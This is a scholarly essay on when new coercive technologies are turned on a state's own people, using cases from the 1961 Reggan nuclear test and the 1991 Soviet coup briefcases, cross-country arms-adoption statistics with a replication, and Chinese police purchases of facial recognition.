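On the night of 21–22 April 1961, officers led by General Maurice Challe seized Algiers to stop de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. France was then preparing its fourth nuclear test at Reggan, in the Algerian Sahara. Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012) retells the popular story in which French scientists rushed to explode the device before the rebels could get it.

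The best evidence for the timing is a document that France's atomic energy commission gave to Bruno Tertrais, who wrote the chapter on France. An order of 30 March had set the test for 24 April or later, but the commission then postponed it to 1 May because the device needed more work. On 23 April, the second day of the putsch, a new order set it for the 24th or later, and the staff fired the device at 6.05 a.m. on 25 April. The putsch therefore seems to have brought the test forward by about a week, and the haste may have spoiled it. A leaked official report puts the yield at between 0.7 and 1.2 kilotons, while the designers had expected 6 to 18.

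The reasons for the haste are less certain, because the evidence for them comes from people's recollections. The physicist Yves Rocard wrote in his 1988 memoirs that Challe telephoned General Jean Thiry, who was in charge of the test, and asked him to keep the "little bomb" for the rebels. Scientists at the site remembered fearing that the rebels in Algiers would use the bomb as a bargaining chip. Pierre Messmer, de Gaulle's former defence minister, said in 1992 that he knew of no pressure from the rebels to stop the test. In 2008 the terrorism expert Brian Jenkins dismissed the whole story as a rumour after speaking to former French officials.

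Tertrais concludes that de Gaulle mainly wanted to show that he was still in charge, while Thiry also worried that the rebels might capture the device. Messmer and two other officials who had worked with de Gaulle gave the same account of his motive in interviews in the 1990s. The orders support this account, because de Gaulle could have had the device destroyed at once if he had chiefly feared its capture. Instead, the staff waited for dawn, when their instruments worked best, and the army went ahead with a planned exercise for 424 soldiers.

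The device would have been of little military use to the rebels because it was not a finished bomb, and the machinery to assemble it was in the test tower, about 50 kilometres from where the parts were stored. The explosion did not defeat the putsch, whose leaders had given up about four hours earlier. But Thiry seems to have hesitated for about a day over which side to obey, and the device's safety depended heavily on his decision.

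If de Gaulle meant this test as a message to the generals, it came closer to factional use than any other nuclear explosion. It still counts as a test because it was already planned and was not used to attack anyone. According to Jadaliyya, an online magazine about the Middle East, France exploded 13 more devices underground in Algeria, 11 of them after Algeria became independent in July 1962. The peace agreement had allowed France to keep its test sites.

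### The Chinese test site in the Cultural Revolution

The Cultural Revolution was a campaign that Mao Zedong began in 1966 to purge his opponents, with the help of radical young people known as Red Guards. It soon divided the engineers at China's main nuclear weapons factory, in Qinghai province, into rival factions.

Wang Enmao, the party leader and military commander in Xinjiang, allegedly threatened to seize the Lop Nor test site in his region unless Mao restrained the Red Guards. The evidence for this is weak. In his chapter on China, Mark Stokes dates the threat to February 1967 but gives no source. Tertrais's introduction to the same book refers to an "indirect threat" around December 1966 and cites a 1987 book. Neither cites a Chinese document. Wang could have used the site to interrupt tests but probably not to acquire an arsenal, because China stored its warheads in Qinghai.

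Tertrais also suggests that political turmoil caused China to hurry a test in December 1967, which then partly failed. Time's *China Bang No. 7* estimated the explosion at about 20 kilotons and said that Beijing's unusual silence had led some people to suspect a partial dud. It also said the Chinese might have deliberately made a smaller bomb to fit on a missile. Even if the test failed, that would not show that China had hurried it.

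In October 1966 China fired a nuclear-armed missile over populated areas, and the warhead exploded at the test site as planned. The launch was probably an authorised test, planned before the Cultural Revolution began. According to Kulacki (2015), in *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles*, the prime minister, Zhou Enlai, chaired the meeting that decided on the test in March 1966, and Mao and Zhou authorised it. Officials feared that Red Guards would seize the train carrying the warheads and delay the test. Kulacki concedes that the Chinese histories he relies on have state approval and that their archives are closed. Stokes writes that radical calls to speed up the weapons programme inspired the launch, and that some people thought it unauthorised. But the only source Stokes cites is an account by the general in charge, which Kulacki says describes a careful process of approval.

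Ordinary troops restored the Chinese government's control of its nuclear weapons programme. In February 1967, soldiers killed 169 civilians while retaking a newspaper building from radicals in the capital of Qinghai province. The next month, Premier Zhou Enlai imposed martial law on the province and put the army in charge of the nuclear weapons factory there.

By 1969 the Chinese government had begun moving its warhead store to the mountains of Shaanxi province. Stokes thinks the unrest may have been one reason, along with fear of a Soviet attack and plans that dated from 1958. Until 1979 the unit that guarded the warheads was separate from the missile force, and it kept most warheads away from the missiles even after the two merged. Keeping them apart made an unauthorised launch harder, but it also meant that an enemy might disarm China by destroying the store or the railways that served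 it.

### The Soviet briefcases in August 1991

In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to stop President Mikhail Gorbachev from signing a treaty that would have given more power to the country's republics. The plotters included the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the head of the KGB, the security service that provided Gorbachev's bodyguards and telephones.

At 4.32 p.m. on 18 August, the coup plotters cut off communications at Gorbachev's holiday house in Crimea. This also disconnected his *Cheget*, a briefcase linked to the nuclear command network. Yazov had the officers who looked after the briefcase bring it to Moscow on the evening of 19 August, and Gorbachev recovered it about two days later, after the coup had failed. Nikolai Sokov traces its movements in his chapter on the Soviet Union, using the officers' testimony.

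Yazov and the chief of the general staff also had briefcases, and experts disagree about what the plotters could have done with the three. Sokov believes that the president's briefcase could authorise a launch only after the warning system had detected an attack, and that the other two gained this power once his had been out of contact for long enough. In another chapter, Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan cite evidence that the Soviet leader could also authorise a first strike, in which case the plotters may have been able to order one. Later accounts of the briefcases also conflict. According to one, the plotters held all three at some point, but according to another, Yazov lost his in the confusion. According to a third, the commanders of the strategic forces secretly cut the plotters off from the command network.

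The plotters seem to have raised the alert level of the nuclear forces for a few hours on 19 August, though the evidence consists of memories. A submarine commander recalled that the Northern Fleet's missile submarines went on alert, and an airman told Sokov that crews had loaded nuclear weapons onto aircraft near Khabarovsk, in the Far East. Sokov thinks the plotters wanted to warn the United States and its allies not to interfere.

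There is no evidence that the coup's leaders threatened Soviet citizens with nuclear weapons. They sent tanks into Moscow instead, and the coup collapsed when officers and soldiers balked at storming the Russian parliament, where Yeltsin was leading the resistance. The leaders could not use the nuclear briefcases to make those troops obey. The coup is therefore better evidence that a faction can take the nuclear controls from a president than that having the controls helps the faction win.

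Gorbachev's government soon took responsibility for his bodyguards away from the KGB, and in December Yeltsin put government communications under a separate agency. After that, plotters would have needed help from more organisations to isolate a president.

### Custody, two people and coded locks

The American government at first had loose control over individual atomic attacks. A written order of 25 July 1945 let the air force drop further atomic bombs as soon as they were ready, so commanders in the Pacific decided when to attack Nagasaki. On 10 August, the day after that attack, President Harry Truman required his permission before a third bomb could be dropped.

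Congress then transferred the weapons from military to civilian control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a commission of five civilians to run the nuclear programme. The commission took custody of the bombs in January 1947, although soldiers still guarded the storage sites. In 1948 Truman refused a request to return the bombs to the armed forces. But moving bombs from civilian storage to aircraft took time, and the Korean War and fear of a surprise Soviet attack weakened the case for keeping the bombs and aircraft apart. By the end of the 1950s, the armed forces held most of the stockpile.

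Feaver explains this as a conflict between two goals, which he calls "always" and "never". The weapons should always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and never otherwise. Under assertive control, civilian leaders keep something the military needs, such as the bomb itself or a code. Under delegative control, officers have usable weapons and their superiors trust them to wait for orders. Assertive control makes a rogue launch less likely, but it may let an enemy prevent retaliation by killing the leaders or cutting their communications.

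In the 1950s, the United States often delegated the authority to use nuclear weapons. Air defence commanders could fire them in combat without specific approval from the president. Many of their aircraft had only one seat, so the two-person rule could not be applied. It requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, each able to recognise a mistake or an unauthorised act by the other. In an underground missile launch centre, for example, two officers must turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both.

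In 1960, members of Congress found that a single 18-year-old sentry with a carbine was guarding American nuclear weapons in Europe. Two years later, President John F. Kennedy ordered permissive action links for the weapons there. These locks keep a weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code.

Early locks on nuclear weapons were weak. About half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had four-digit combination locks in the early 1980s, according to Tertrais. A thief who tried one combination every five seconds would get through all 10,000 in less than 14 hours. Later locks disable the weapon after several wrong attempts.

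| Control | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian custody | A commander using weapons he does not have | Guards seizing the store, or a civilian leader ordering an attack |
| Two-person rule | One person stealing or firing a weapon alone | Two people conspiring, or obeying a valid order |
| Coded lock | A rogue unit or thief using a captured weapon quickly | Use by anyone with the code, or theft of the nuclear material inside |

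Pauly and Sagan warn that even the best locks only delay someone who seizes a weapon. That delay may be enough if loyal troops are nearby. In January 1990, nationalists in Azerbaijan reportedly tried to seize Soviet nuclear weapons near Baku. An anonymous participant told Sokov that a crowd blocked the runway as bombers were about to fly the weapons out, and that one crew dispersed the crowd by firing the aircraft's cannon into the concrete. Sokov does not say whether the weapons had coded locks.

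Other countries have relied more on trust. Britain's last air-dropped nuclear bombs, withdrawn in 1998, were armed with a bicycle lock key. As of 2013, British submarine commanders could still launch their missiles without a code from outside the submarine. This makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by destroying the government, but it also gives a few officers the power to launch nuclear missiles without anyone on land being able to physically stop them.

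### The debate over sole authority

These controls do not stop an American president from ordering a nuclear attack without the agreement of Congress, the defence secretary or anyone else. An aide carries a briefcase with the attack options, and the president uses codes on a card to prove his identity to officers at the Pentagon. Those officers then send the launch order and the codes that the crews need, so the locks enforce the president's authority rather than limit it.

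Supporters of this system emphasise speed. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about half an hour, and one from a nearby submarine could arrive much sooner, so a president might have only minutes to respond. A second person with a veto might be unreachable or hesitate, and an enemy who expected this would have less to fear from attacking. Sole authority also keeps the decision with an elected civilian.

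Critics reply that a president who wants to strike first usually has time to consult. Since 2016 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill to forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorised one, but Congress has not passed it. Opponents say that the bill would weaken the American promise to defend allies, and that a president might need to act before an enemy launched its missiles. In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested a milder rule, under which the defence secretary would confirm that an order for first use was genuine and the attorney general would confirm that it was legal.

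The last safeguard at present is the duty of officers to refuse an illegal order. General Robert Kehler, a former commander of the American nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in November 2017 that he would have questioned an order he thought illegal, but he could not say exactly what would have happened next. A junior launch crew is less able to judge whether an order is legal, because it sees a valid code but not the president's reasons.

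Officials have sometimes tried to add informal checks. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, later said he had told commanders during Richard Nixon's last days as president in 1974 to consult him about unusual orders. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, reportedly reminded senior officers to include him in any discussion of a nuclear launch. Both men may have reduced the risk of a reckless order. But an official who can block a president on his own judgment also has power that nobody elected him to use, which is a form of the guardianship dilemma.

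A second signature required by law would avoid that problem. It makes most sense for first strikes, when there is usually time to get the signature and a mistake would start a nuclear war. A faction that had captured only the presidency would also find it harder to launch an attack. But the president chooses the defence secretary and the attorney general, and could appoint people who would agree.

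### The five facts for nuclear weapons

- **First use:** 6 August 1945, by the United States on Hiroshima.
- **First internal use:** none. The French test of April 1961 comes closest, if a show of authority during a putsch counts.
- **Gap:** open after 81 years.
- **Control:** in the United States, the president decides on use, while custody passed from the army to a civilian commission and back to the armed forces. In the Soviet Union, the president shared control with the defence minister and the general staff.
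- **People needed:** about 130,000 at the peak of the project that built the first bombs, but only 12 aboard the aircraft that attacked Hiroshima. Today one person can give the American order, although officers and crews must still carry it out.

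## How the historical cases compare, and what cross-country data add

The table below has a separate row for gunpowder in each region, and it splits the later technologies wherever their dates differ.

| Technology | First use | First internal use | Gap | Control | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek fire | 670s, on an Arab fleet | 727, on a rival emperor's fleet | 49–55 years | The emperor | A few per siphon, thousands for a fleet |
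| Gunpowder, China | 904, between warlords, if "flying fire" was gunpowder | 904 on the same reading | Zero on that reading | Warlords, then imperial armies | One per hand-held gun, thousands for an army |
| Gunpowder, Europe | 1327, on the Scots | 1382 at the latest, by rebels from Ghent | 55 years at most | Kings, nobles and towns | A small crew per cannon, many more for a siege |
| Gunpowder, Japan | Possibly 1549, between lords | The same, or by 1563–64 | Zero or about 15 years | Regional lords, some Buddhist leagues | One per musket, hundreds to use muskets well |
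| Optical telegraph | 1794, for war news | 1799, in the coup of Brumaire | About 5 years | The French state | About 1,000 operators, few who knew the code |
| Railway | 1830, civilian | 1842 at the latest, on English strikers | About 12 years | Mostly private companies | A small crew per train, many track workers |
| Electric telegraph | Late 1830s, civilian | 1848 at the latest, on the Chartists | About 10 years | Companies in Britain, the state in France | One clerk at each end, plus repair crews |
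| Tear gas | March 1913, by the Paris police | March 1913, on one barricaded man | Zero | Police forces and armies | One officer |
| Lethal gas | April 1915, at Ypres | 1921 at Tambov, or 1940 at the latest | About 6 or 25 years | Armies, air forces, Nazi officials | A small gun crew or aircrew, plus chemists |
| Military aircraft | October 1911, in Libya | May 1913, by Mexican rebels | About 1.5 years | Air forces, rebels, private companies | One or two aboard |
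| Armed drones | October 2001, in Afghanistan | September 2015, by Pakistan | About 14 years | The CIA and armed forces, later many others | Over a hundred for a Predator patrol, one or two for a small drone |
| Nuclear weapons | August 1945, on Hiroshima | None | Open | In the United States, the president | One to give the order, crews to carry it out |

### Which hypothesis fits each case

Leaving civilian use aside, external use came first in seven of the twelve rows: Greek fire, European gunpowder, the optical telegraph, lethal gas, aircraft, drones and nuclear weapons. Internal use came first for tear gas and railways. It probably came first for the electric telegraph too, since the British government seized the network six years before Britain's next European war, and it may have for gunpowder in China and Japan. Famous cases are not a representative sample, so seven in twelve is not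 an estimate of how often rulers use a new technology against outsiders first.

The outward-first hypothesis fits nuclear weapons best, because nobody has used them internally. It also fits Greek fire, European guns, aircraft and drones, which all came into internal use later, without any documented link to soldiers returning from abroad. The inward-first hypothesis fits French tear gas well, but it fits British railways less securely, because Britain had no European war to fight.

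The best examples of a weapon that states used abroad and then at home come from the later history of gas. American police got tear gas from an army agency and its veterans, and Iraqi forces gassed Iranians before they gassed Iraqi Kurds. The optical telegraph is only technically an example. The plotters of 1799 used lines that the government had built for war news, but those lines had always been in France. British air control is a counterexample, since the Royal Air Force bombed colonial villages for years but never bombed strikers in Britain.

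Cases in which a ruler faced foreign and domestic threats at once are more informative. In the summer of 1793, revolutionary France was fighting foreign armies and risings in Lyon and the Vendée, and it ordered its first telegraph line towards the northern front. In 1983, Iraq was fighting both Iran and Kurdish rebels, and it used gas on the Iranians first. In both cases the foreign enemy was probably the greater danger. These rulers may have used the new technology against whichever armed enemy threatened them most, which would also explain why Michael II burned a rebel fleet in 822.

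### Conditions for early internal use

Early internal use is most closely associated with an ongoing contest for power. Chinese warlords, Japanese lords and Mexican rebels all used new weapons against compatriots while fighting over who should rule. The United States faced no armed revolt, and it had armed drones for years without using them at home. But a contest alone is not enough, since neither side used a nuclear weapon in the Algiers putsch of 1961 or the Soviet coup of 1991.

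Those crises differed from the Mexican one partly in how selective the weapon was, meaning how well the ruler could spare the people and property he needed. A nuclear bomb would destroy the ruler's own capital, whereas a policeman can use tear gas on one room. The ruler may not care about sparing the innocent, and the Iraqi aircrews who gassed Halabja did not try to.

Small crews helped rulers and rebels who could not rely on their own soldiers. Álvaro Obregón in Mexico, Francisco Franco in Spain and the Haitian government all used foreign pilots or contractors. But a small crew is neither necessary nor sufficient for a technology to be used at home. Leo III needed a fleet to burn the rebels of 727, and the British army sent battalions by train in 1842. The atomic bomb needed a crew of only 12 to drop it on Hiroshima, but it was used on a foreign city.

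Central control has the weakest connection with early internal use. Byzantine emperors controlled Greek fire closely but did not use it on a rebel fleet for about half a century. Rebels could buy aeroplanes on the open market, and they were bombing their government's ships within eighteen months of the first air raid. Control seems to affect who uses a weapon more than when they use it. Twelve rows are too few to measure any of these effects separately, particularly as the conditions often occur together.

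### Well-armed autocracies since 1820

Most dates in the table are for the first state or faction in the world to use a technology. Later buyers may behave differently, as Pakistan, Ethiopia and Haiti did with armed drones. Data on how weapons spread between countries can show whether acquiring them changes a country's politics.

In *Jumping the Gun* (2023), Hariri and Wingender recorded when independent countries adopted 29 military technologies between 1820 and 2010, from muskets to tanks, attack aircraft and combat helicopters. They then examined whether well-armed autocracies were less likely to become democracies. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* (2023), a skilled soldier of the early nineteenth century could fire a flintlock musket two or three times a minute and hit a target up to 75 metres away.

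Better weapons spread from rich countries to poor ones. Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development* (2024) reports that the poorest countries in 2010 had lower incomes per head than the richest countries had in 1820, yet had adopted, on average, as many military technologies as the rich group had in the 1960s. Prices help explain this. An assault rifle costs the American government only two and a half times as much as a flintlock did in the first half of the nineteenth century.

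In *The Perils of Modern Arms*, Hariri and Wingender estimate that autocracies with more advanced arms than the median autocracy are half as likely to democratise, after adjusting for income per head. This adjustment matters because rich countries usually have better weapons and are also more likely to become democracies. With the same few modern tanks, a poor dictatorship can therefore count as well armed when a rich one does not.

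This comparison cannot show that the weapons kept the autocrats in power. A ruler who is already strong may find it easier to buy weapons, which would make the weapons look more useful than they are. But a ruler may also arm himself because he expects a revolt, which would make the weapons look less useful than they are.

To deal with this, Hariri and Wingender used an instrumental variable. This method finds an outside influence on the supposed cause and uses only the part of the variation that comes from that influence. Their outside influence was distance from other countries that already had the weapons, and the method works roughly as follows:

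1. For each country and year, they looked at which other countries had adopted the technologies. They weighted each adopter by the inverse of its distance, so an adopter 500 kilometres away counts ten times as much as one 5,000 kilometres away.
2. From these figures they predicted how well armed the country would be because of its location, whatever its own ruler wanted.
3. They tested whether autocracies with higher predicted levels of arms democratised less often.

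The University of Copenhagen estimates the difference between the autocracies with the most and the least advanced arms at about 1.3 percentage points a year, or 13 to 14 points over ten years.

The method works only if being near well-armed countries affects democratisation through arms alone. That is a demanding assumption, since ideas and political pressure also cross borders. Many early adopters were in Western Europe, and their democratic ideas would have made nearby autocracies more likely to democratise, which would hide some of the effect of arms. Soviet pressure on neighbouring states would have made that effect look larger than it was.

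### The replication

In *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023) reproduced the main results using the original data and code, then tested the robustness of those results in three ways.

First, Sen and colleagues changed how much each technology counts. The original measure gives every technology the same weight, so a nineteenth-century rifle counts as much as a jet fighter. They divided each technology's weight by the number of years since its adoption, so in 2000 a technology from 1999 had a weight of 1 and one from 1900 had a weight of 1/100. The estimates hardly changed in size, but some became less statistically significant, and distance predicted arms somewhat less strongly.

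They also repeated the analysis leaving out one country, decade or region of the world at a time. No single omission changed the results much, so the finding does not depend on one unusual dictatorship or one decade of revolutions.

The third test raised more doubt. The original study had reported that the distance measure was unrelated to income, trade, wars between states and other military disputes, which suggested that distance did not affect democracy through any of these. Sen and colleagues shuffled the measure among countries 1,000 times and counted how often chance produced a relationship at least as strong as the one in the actual data. This happened 21 times for wars, once for income and never for trade or disputes. Because chance so rarely produced such strong relationships, they are probably real, and distance may have influenced democratisation through war or trade as well as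 through arms.

This does not overturn the study, because the shuffling was a shortcut. Sen and colleagues shuffled the finished distance measure instead of rebuilding it from scratch 1,000 times, which would have taken about ten days at roughly 15 minutes per rebuild. Neighbouring countries have similar values, and shuffling breaks up that pattern, which can make a coincidence look rarer than it is. The association between advanced arms and fewer democratisations is therefore well supported, but the claim that arms cause the difference is less secure.

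### Coercive imbalance and repression

A fall in democratisation is only indirect evidence that rulers use weapons on their subjects. An autocrat with modern arms could also stay in power without using them at home, because he needs fewer conscripts and less tax revenue and so has less reason to offer people the vote.

Hariri and Wingender's 2024 study in the Journal of Politics comes closer to the question because it also measures violent repression. It covers 1850 to 2010 and examines coercive imbalance, in which a state's weapons are more advanced than its economy. The journal's summary of the study, *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, reports that most countries in every region except Western Europe had this imbalance. In Western Europe, the same industrial firms had developed weapons and the civilian economy together.

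States with a larger imbalance were less democratic and used violent repression more often. They also had more corrupt bureaucracies and invested less in gathering information about their people, for instance through censuses. Hariri and Wingender again used distance, combined with the dates of new inventions, to argue that the imbalance caused these differences. The journal replicated the analysis, but the causal argument depends on much the same assumption that Sen and colleagues questioned in the earlier study.

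Even this evidence does not show which weapons the governments used. A state that buys jet fighters may still repress its people with police and rifles. Having the jets might give rulers the confidence to order a crackdown, or the purchase might only be a sign that the rulers spend freely on all their armed forces.

### Why states adopt weapons sooner

The 2025 Correlates of War data set, which extends the record to 2023 and adds armed drones, helps explain why states acquire weapons. Hariri and Wingender use it to study the adoption lag, the time between a technology's first adoption anywhere and its adoption by a particular state. France adopted artillery with an effective recoil mechanism in 1898 and Germany in 1904, so Germany's lag was six years.

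Each of five factors, taken alone, was associated with adoption four to seven years sooner: involvement in a war between states, adoption by a neighbour, material strength, higher income and democracy. But these factors overlap, since Western European states were often rich, strong, democratic and close to other early adopters.

Hariri and Wingender therefore added country fixed effects, which compare each state with itself rather than, say, France with Bolivia. They could then test whether a state adopted a technology faster than usual if, during the ten years after the technology first appeared, it was at war or a neighbour had the weapon. War was associated with adoption about 2.5 years sooner, and a neighbour's adoption with about 3.2 years sooner. The other three factors no longer had a clear effect, partly because a country's rank in wealth and strength changes slowly.

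This fits the security dilemma, and rulers have good reason to think better arms will help them abroad. Across 103 wars since 1816, states that started a war with more advanced arms than their target won 89 per cent of the time, while those with less advanced arms won 50 per cent.

But the calculation leaves out strikes, revolts and coups, so it cannot show that foreign threats matter more than domestic ones. It also counts any war in the ten years after a technology appeared, including wars that began after the state had adopted it. Some governments may have armed first and gone to war because they expected to win. Neighbours may also adopt the same weapons because they buy from the same salesmen or face similar revolts.

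### Military and civilian adoption

Armed forces often adopt a dual-use technology faster than civilians do. The British Navy Board first ordered copper sheathing for large warships in 1779, to protect their wooden hulls from shipworm and weed. By 1786 the whole Royal Navy had it, compared with only 3 per cent of the merchant ships registered by Lloyd's of London. The merchant figure was still 18 per cent in 1816. Navies also replaced sail with steam much faster than merchant fleets did.

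Hariri and Wingender attribute this to organisation. A navy can make one decision for all its ships, while hundreds of shipowners each have to decide whether copper is worth the money. Russia adopted a new magazine rifle in 1891 and made two million within five years, enough for every soldier. A government that can re-equip its forces this fast may gain an advantage over its citizens even when both can buy the technology.

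This pattern has exceptions. Private companies built Britain's railways and electric telegraphs before the British army had much use for them, and Burmese rebels used cheap commercial drones before the Burmese army did. Governments have the clearest lead when a technology is expensive and one office can order it for everyone.

### Resistance, revolts and coups

Weapons that states may have bought for foreign-policy reasons still appear to affect politics at home. Hariri and Wingender used a list of resistance movements since 1900 to study what happened after organised resistance to an autocracy began. They split autocracies by whether their arms were more or less advanced than the median, after adjusting for income, global trends and lasting differences between regimes.

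In the less well-armed autocracies, the start of a resistance movement raised the probability of democratisation by 15 percentage points one year later, and the probability stayed higher for at least four more years. In the better-armed autocracies, the increase after one year was too small to distinguish from chance, and after that it was about zero.

Since 1816, less well-armed autocracies have democratised about twice as often as better-armed ones. Most of the difference arose before the Second World War and after 1989. During the Cold War, a superpower's support may have mattered more to a dictator than his own arsenal.

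Advanced arms were also associated with fewer regime changes of every other kind except military coups. This pattern is consistent with the guardianship dilemma. Hariri and Wingender suggest that two effects may cancel each other out. Better arms make it easier for officers to seize power, but they may also make officers more content. The political scientist Samuel Huntington made the second point in 1991, writing of soldiers that "new equipment will make them happy".

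These results weaken the argument that citizens can ignore a weapon because their government bought it for defence. A government that buys tanks because its neighbour has them still has the tanks when protesters fill the capital. But the results do not support the inward-first hypothesis. That hypothesis concerns the order of use, and a state could fight several foreign wars with its tanks before sending them against a crowd.

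### What the data leave out

The data set records possession, not use. Its appendix dates the first armed drone, the Predator, to 1995, although the United States did not test-fire a missile from one until 2001. It counts early military aircraft only once a state had heavy bombers or aircraft with on-board machine guns, so it misses the small bombs that an Italian pilot dropped on Libya in 1911. It also covers only governments, so it omits the aeroplane that Obregón's rebels bought in 1913 and largely misses factional use by challengers.

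The data also don't include quantities, so a state with a dozen jet fighters counts the same as one with a thousand, even though the second could patrol many more rebellious provinces at once.

The choice of weapons also limits the conclusions. Hariri and Wingender included only conventional arms designed to kill, which excludes tear gas, railways, telegraphs and nuclear weapons. They also left out ballistic missiles, and naval weapons because landlocked countries have no use for them. The data overlap with the historical cases only for aircraft, drones and the later gunpowder weapons, so they cannot confirm inferences from the other cases.

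Leaving out missiles and warships affects the two main findings differently. The political effects of the 29 technologies are probably stronger than those of military technology in general, because the list favours weapons that governments can use on their subjects. But the omission probably makes foreign threats look less important as a reason for buying weapons, since missiles and warships are mainly for use against other states. War and neighbours' purchases speed up adoption even of weapons suited to repression, which is therefore fairly good evidence for the outward-first account of why states buy weapons.

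Hariri and Wingender's updated data cover 31 technologies in eight categories, including ballistic missiles (*Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023*, 2026). The missile data could help test the repression explanation, because governments seldom fire ballistic missiles at protesters. If missiles were associated with fewer democratisations as strongly as tanks are, repression would be a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern.

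## Facial recognition in China

The cross-country data on arms leave out surveillance, which can help a government control people without using weapons. Chinese police use facial recognition on a very large scale, and China publishes enough of its government contracts for economists to study when police bought the software and what happened afterwards.

### From a camera to an arrest

Police need four things to make the software useful:

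1. Cameras supply images clear enough to compare.
2. A database holds photographs of people whose names the police know, for example from identity cards.
3. The software turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how close it is to the lists in the database. It reports a match if the difference is below a threshold that someone has chosen.
4. Officers decide whether to believe the match, and then watch, question or arrest the person.

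A looser matching threshold catches more wanted people but also wrongly flags more people. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes a contract that a city police department in Heilongjiang, in north-east China, signed in August 2018, which required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

Facial recognition software needs a database of photographs. Governments have photographs of their own citizens but seldom of a foreign population, so they have a practical reason to use the software at home first.

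### Government money and commercial uses

American government agencies paid for much of the early research on facial recognition. In the 1960s the mathematician Woodrow Bledsoe worked on matching photographs of faces, reportedly for an intelligence agency. From 1993 the Department of Defense paid for a large collection of face photographs that researchers could use to test their methods.

In October 1998 the London borough of Newham connected facial recognition software to its street cameras to look for known offenders. This was one of the first documented operational uses of the technology. American forces later collected face images in Iraq and Afghanistan, so internal use came before external use. This order only weakly supports the inward-first hypothesis, because the technology suits a government that already has photographs of its subjects.

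Much of the later growth was commercial. Facebook began suggesting names for the faces in its users' photographs in 2010, and by 2017 people could unlock a phone or pay for a meal with their faces. Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms, of which only 14 per cent won a contract from the police or another public security agency.

### Purchases after unrest

Beraja and colleagues counted unrest using GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports, and found 9,267 incidents in China between 2014 and 2020. They then searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between facial-recognition firms and public security agencies. They could then compare quarterly unrest and purchases in each prefecture, the level of government below the province.

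Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. Roughly 18 more incidents in a prefecture (one standard deviation) led to about 0.7 more contracts (0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to it.

A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for technology. To separate the effect of unrest from such causes, Beraja and colleagues used the weather as an instrumental variable, much as Hariri and Wingender used distance. They combined 18 weather measurements with whether unrest had occurred elsewhere in China that day, and used a statistical routine to choose the best predictors of local unrest. The strongest predictor was thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere. Predicted unrest raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. However, the method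 splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was only 0.24.

A storm could also affect purchases by hurting the local economy, but the result hardly changed when Beraja and colleagues adjusted for income and government revenue. Weather alone did not predict purchases, which is reassuring, but it did not predict unrest well either, so the method depends heavily on unrest elsewhere. If protests in several cities led Beijing to tell police in the most restless prefectures to buy equipment, the data might look much the same.

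### The effect on later unrest

It is harder to show that facial recognition reduced unrest, because police bought it where they expected trouble. MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* quotes the economists as saying they "cannot directly estimate the effect". They instead tested if the kinds of weather that usually bring unrest brought less of it where police already had more of the software.

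A stock of facial recognition one standard deviation larger cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in the combined stock of software and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone had no detectable effect, perhaps because officers could not search so many images themselves. The estimate of a quarter is fairly uncertain, because in two of the four versions of the calculation, chance alone would produce a result this large more than one time in twenty.

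News reports are an imperfect record of unrest in a country that censors its press. If prefectures that bought facial recognition also became better at suppressing news, unrest would appear to fall even if people protested as often as before. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally tolerated reports of local unrest. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. The similar results make censorship a less likely explanation, but they would also appear if prefectures suppressed news of all three equally well.

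After unrest, police increased their purchases of cameras even more than their purchases of facial recognition software. Police who had bought the software later hired fewer officers and gave a larger share of new recruits desk jobs. Beraja and colleagues found no significant effect from facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools, which counts against the idea that well-run places simply had both more technology and less unrest. Adjusting for police hiring made little difference. But the data do not cover informants or online monitoring, so some of the apparent effect of facial recognition may be due to a wider security campaign.

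The change in hiring suggests that the software saves some labour, though Chinese rulers still need many people to maintain control. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, points out that control still depends on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations.

### What the firms gained

Firms that won a public security contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 per cent. About five were for commercial customers and three or four for government. Beraja and colleagues think access to police data helped, since a firm can use what it learns from street cameras to improve a product for shops.

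A firm that wins a police contract may be better than its rivals or have better political connections. The economists therefore compared these firms with others that won contracts from banks, schools and similar public bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. The police contractors still produced about ten more products. After the economists also controlled for the firm's size and the contract's value, the difference fell to four and was no longer statistically significant, although it remained significant when they used the weather to predict unrest. A contract could help a firm partly through the money it brings, so this adjustment may remove part of the real effect.

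If the findings are right, spending on repression improved commercial technology, which in turn made repression easier. But the evidence concerns face-matching software from the 2010s, and the effects may differ in size for newer AI, such as chatbots based on large language models.

### Identifying suspects and predicting dissent

Facial recognition did not prevent the protests against China's pandemic restrictions in November 2022, when people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI is good at identifying a known suspect but poor at finding unknown dissidents in a whole population. Suppose software scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and judges 99 per cent of people correctly. It will catch nearly all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police must then ignore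 most of the alerts or spend their time harassing loyal citizens.

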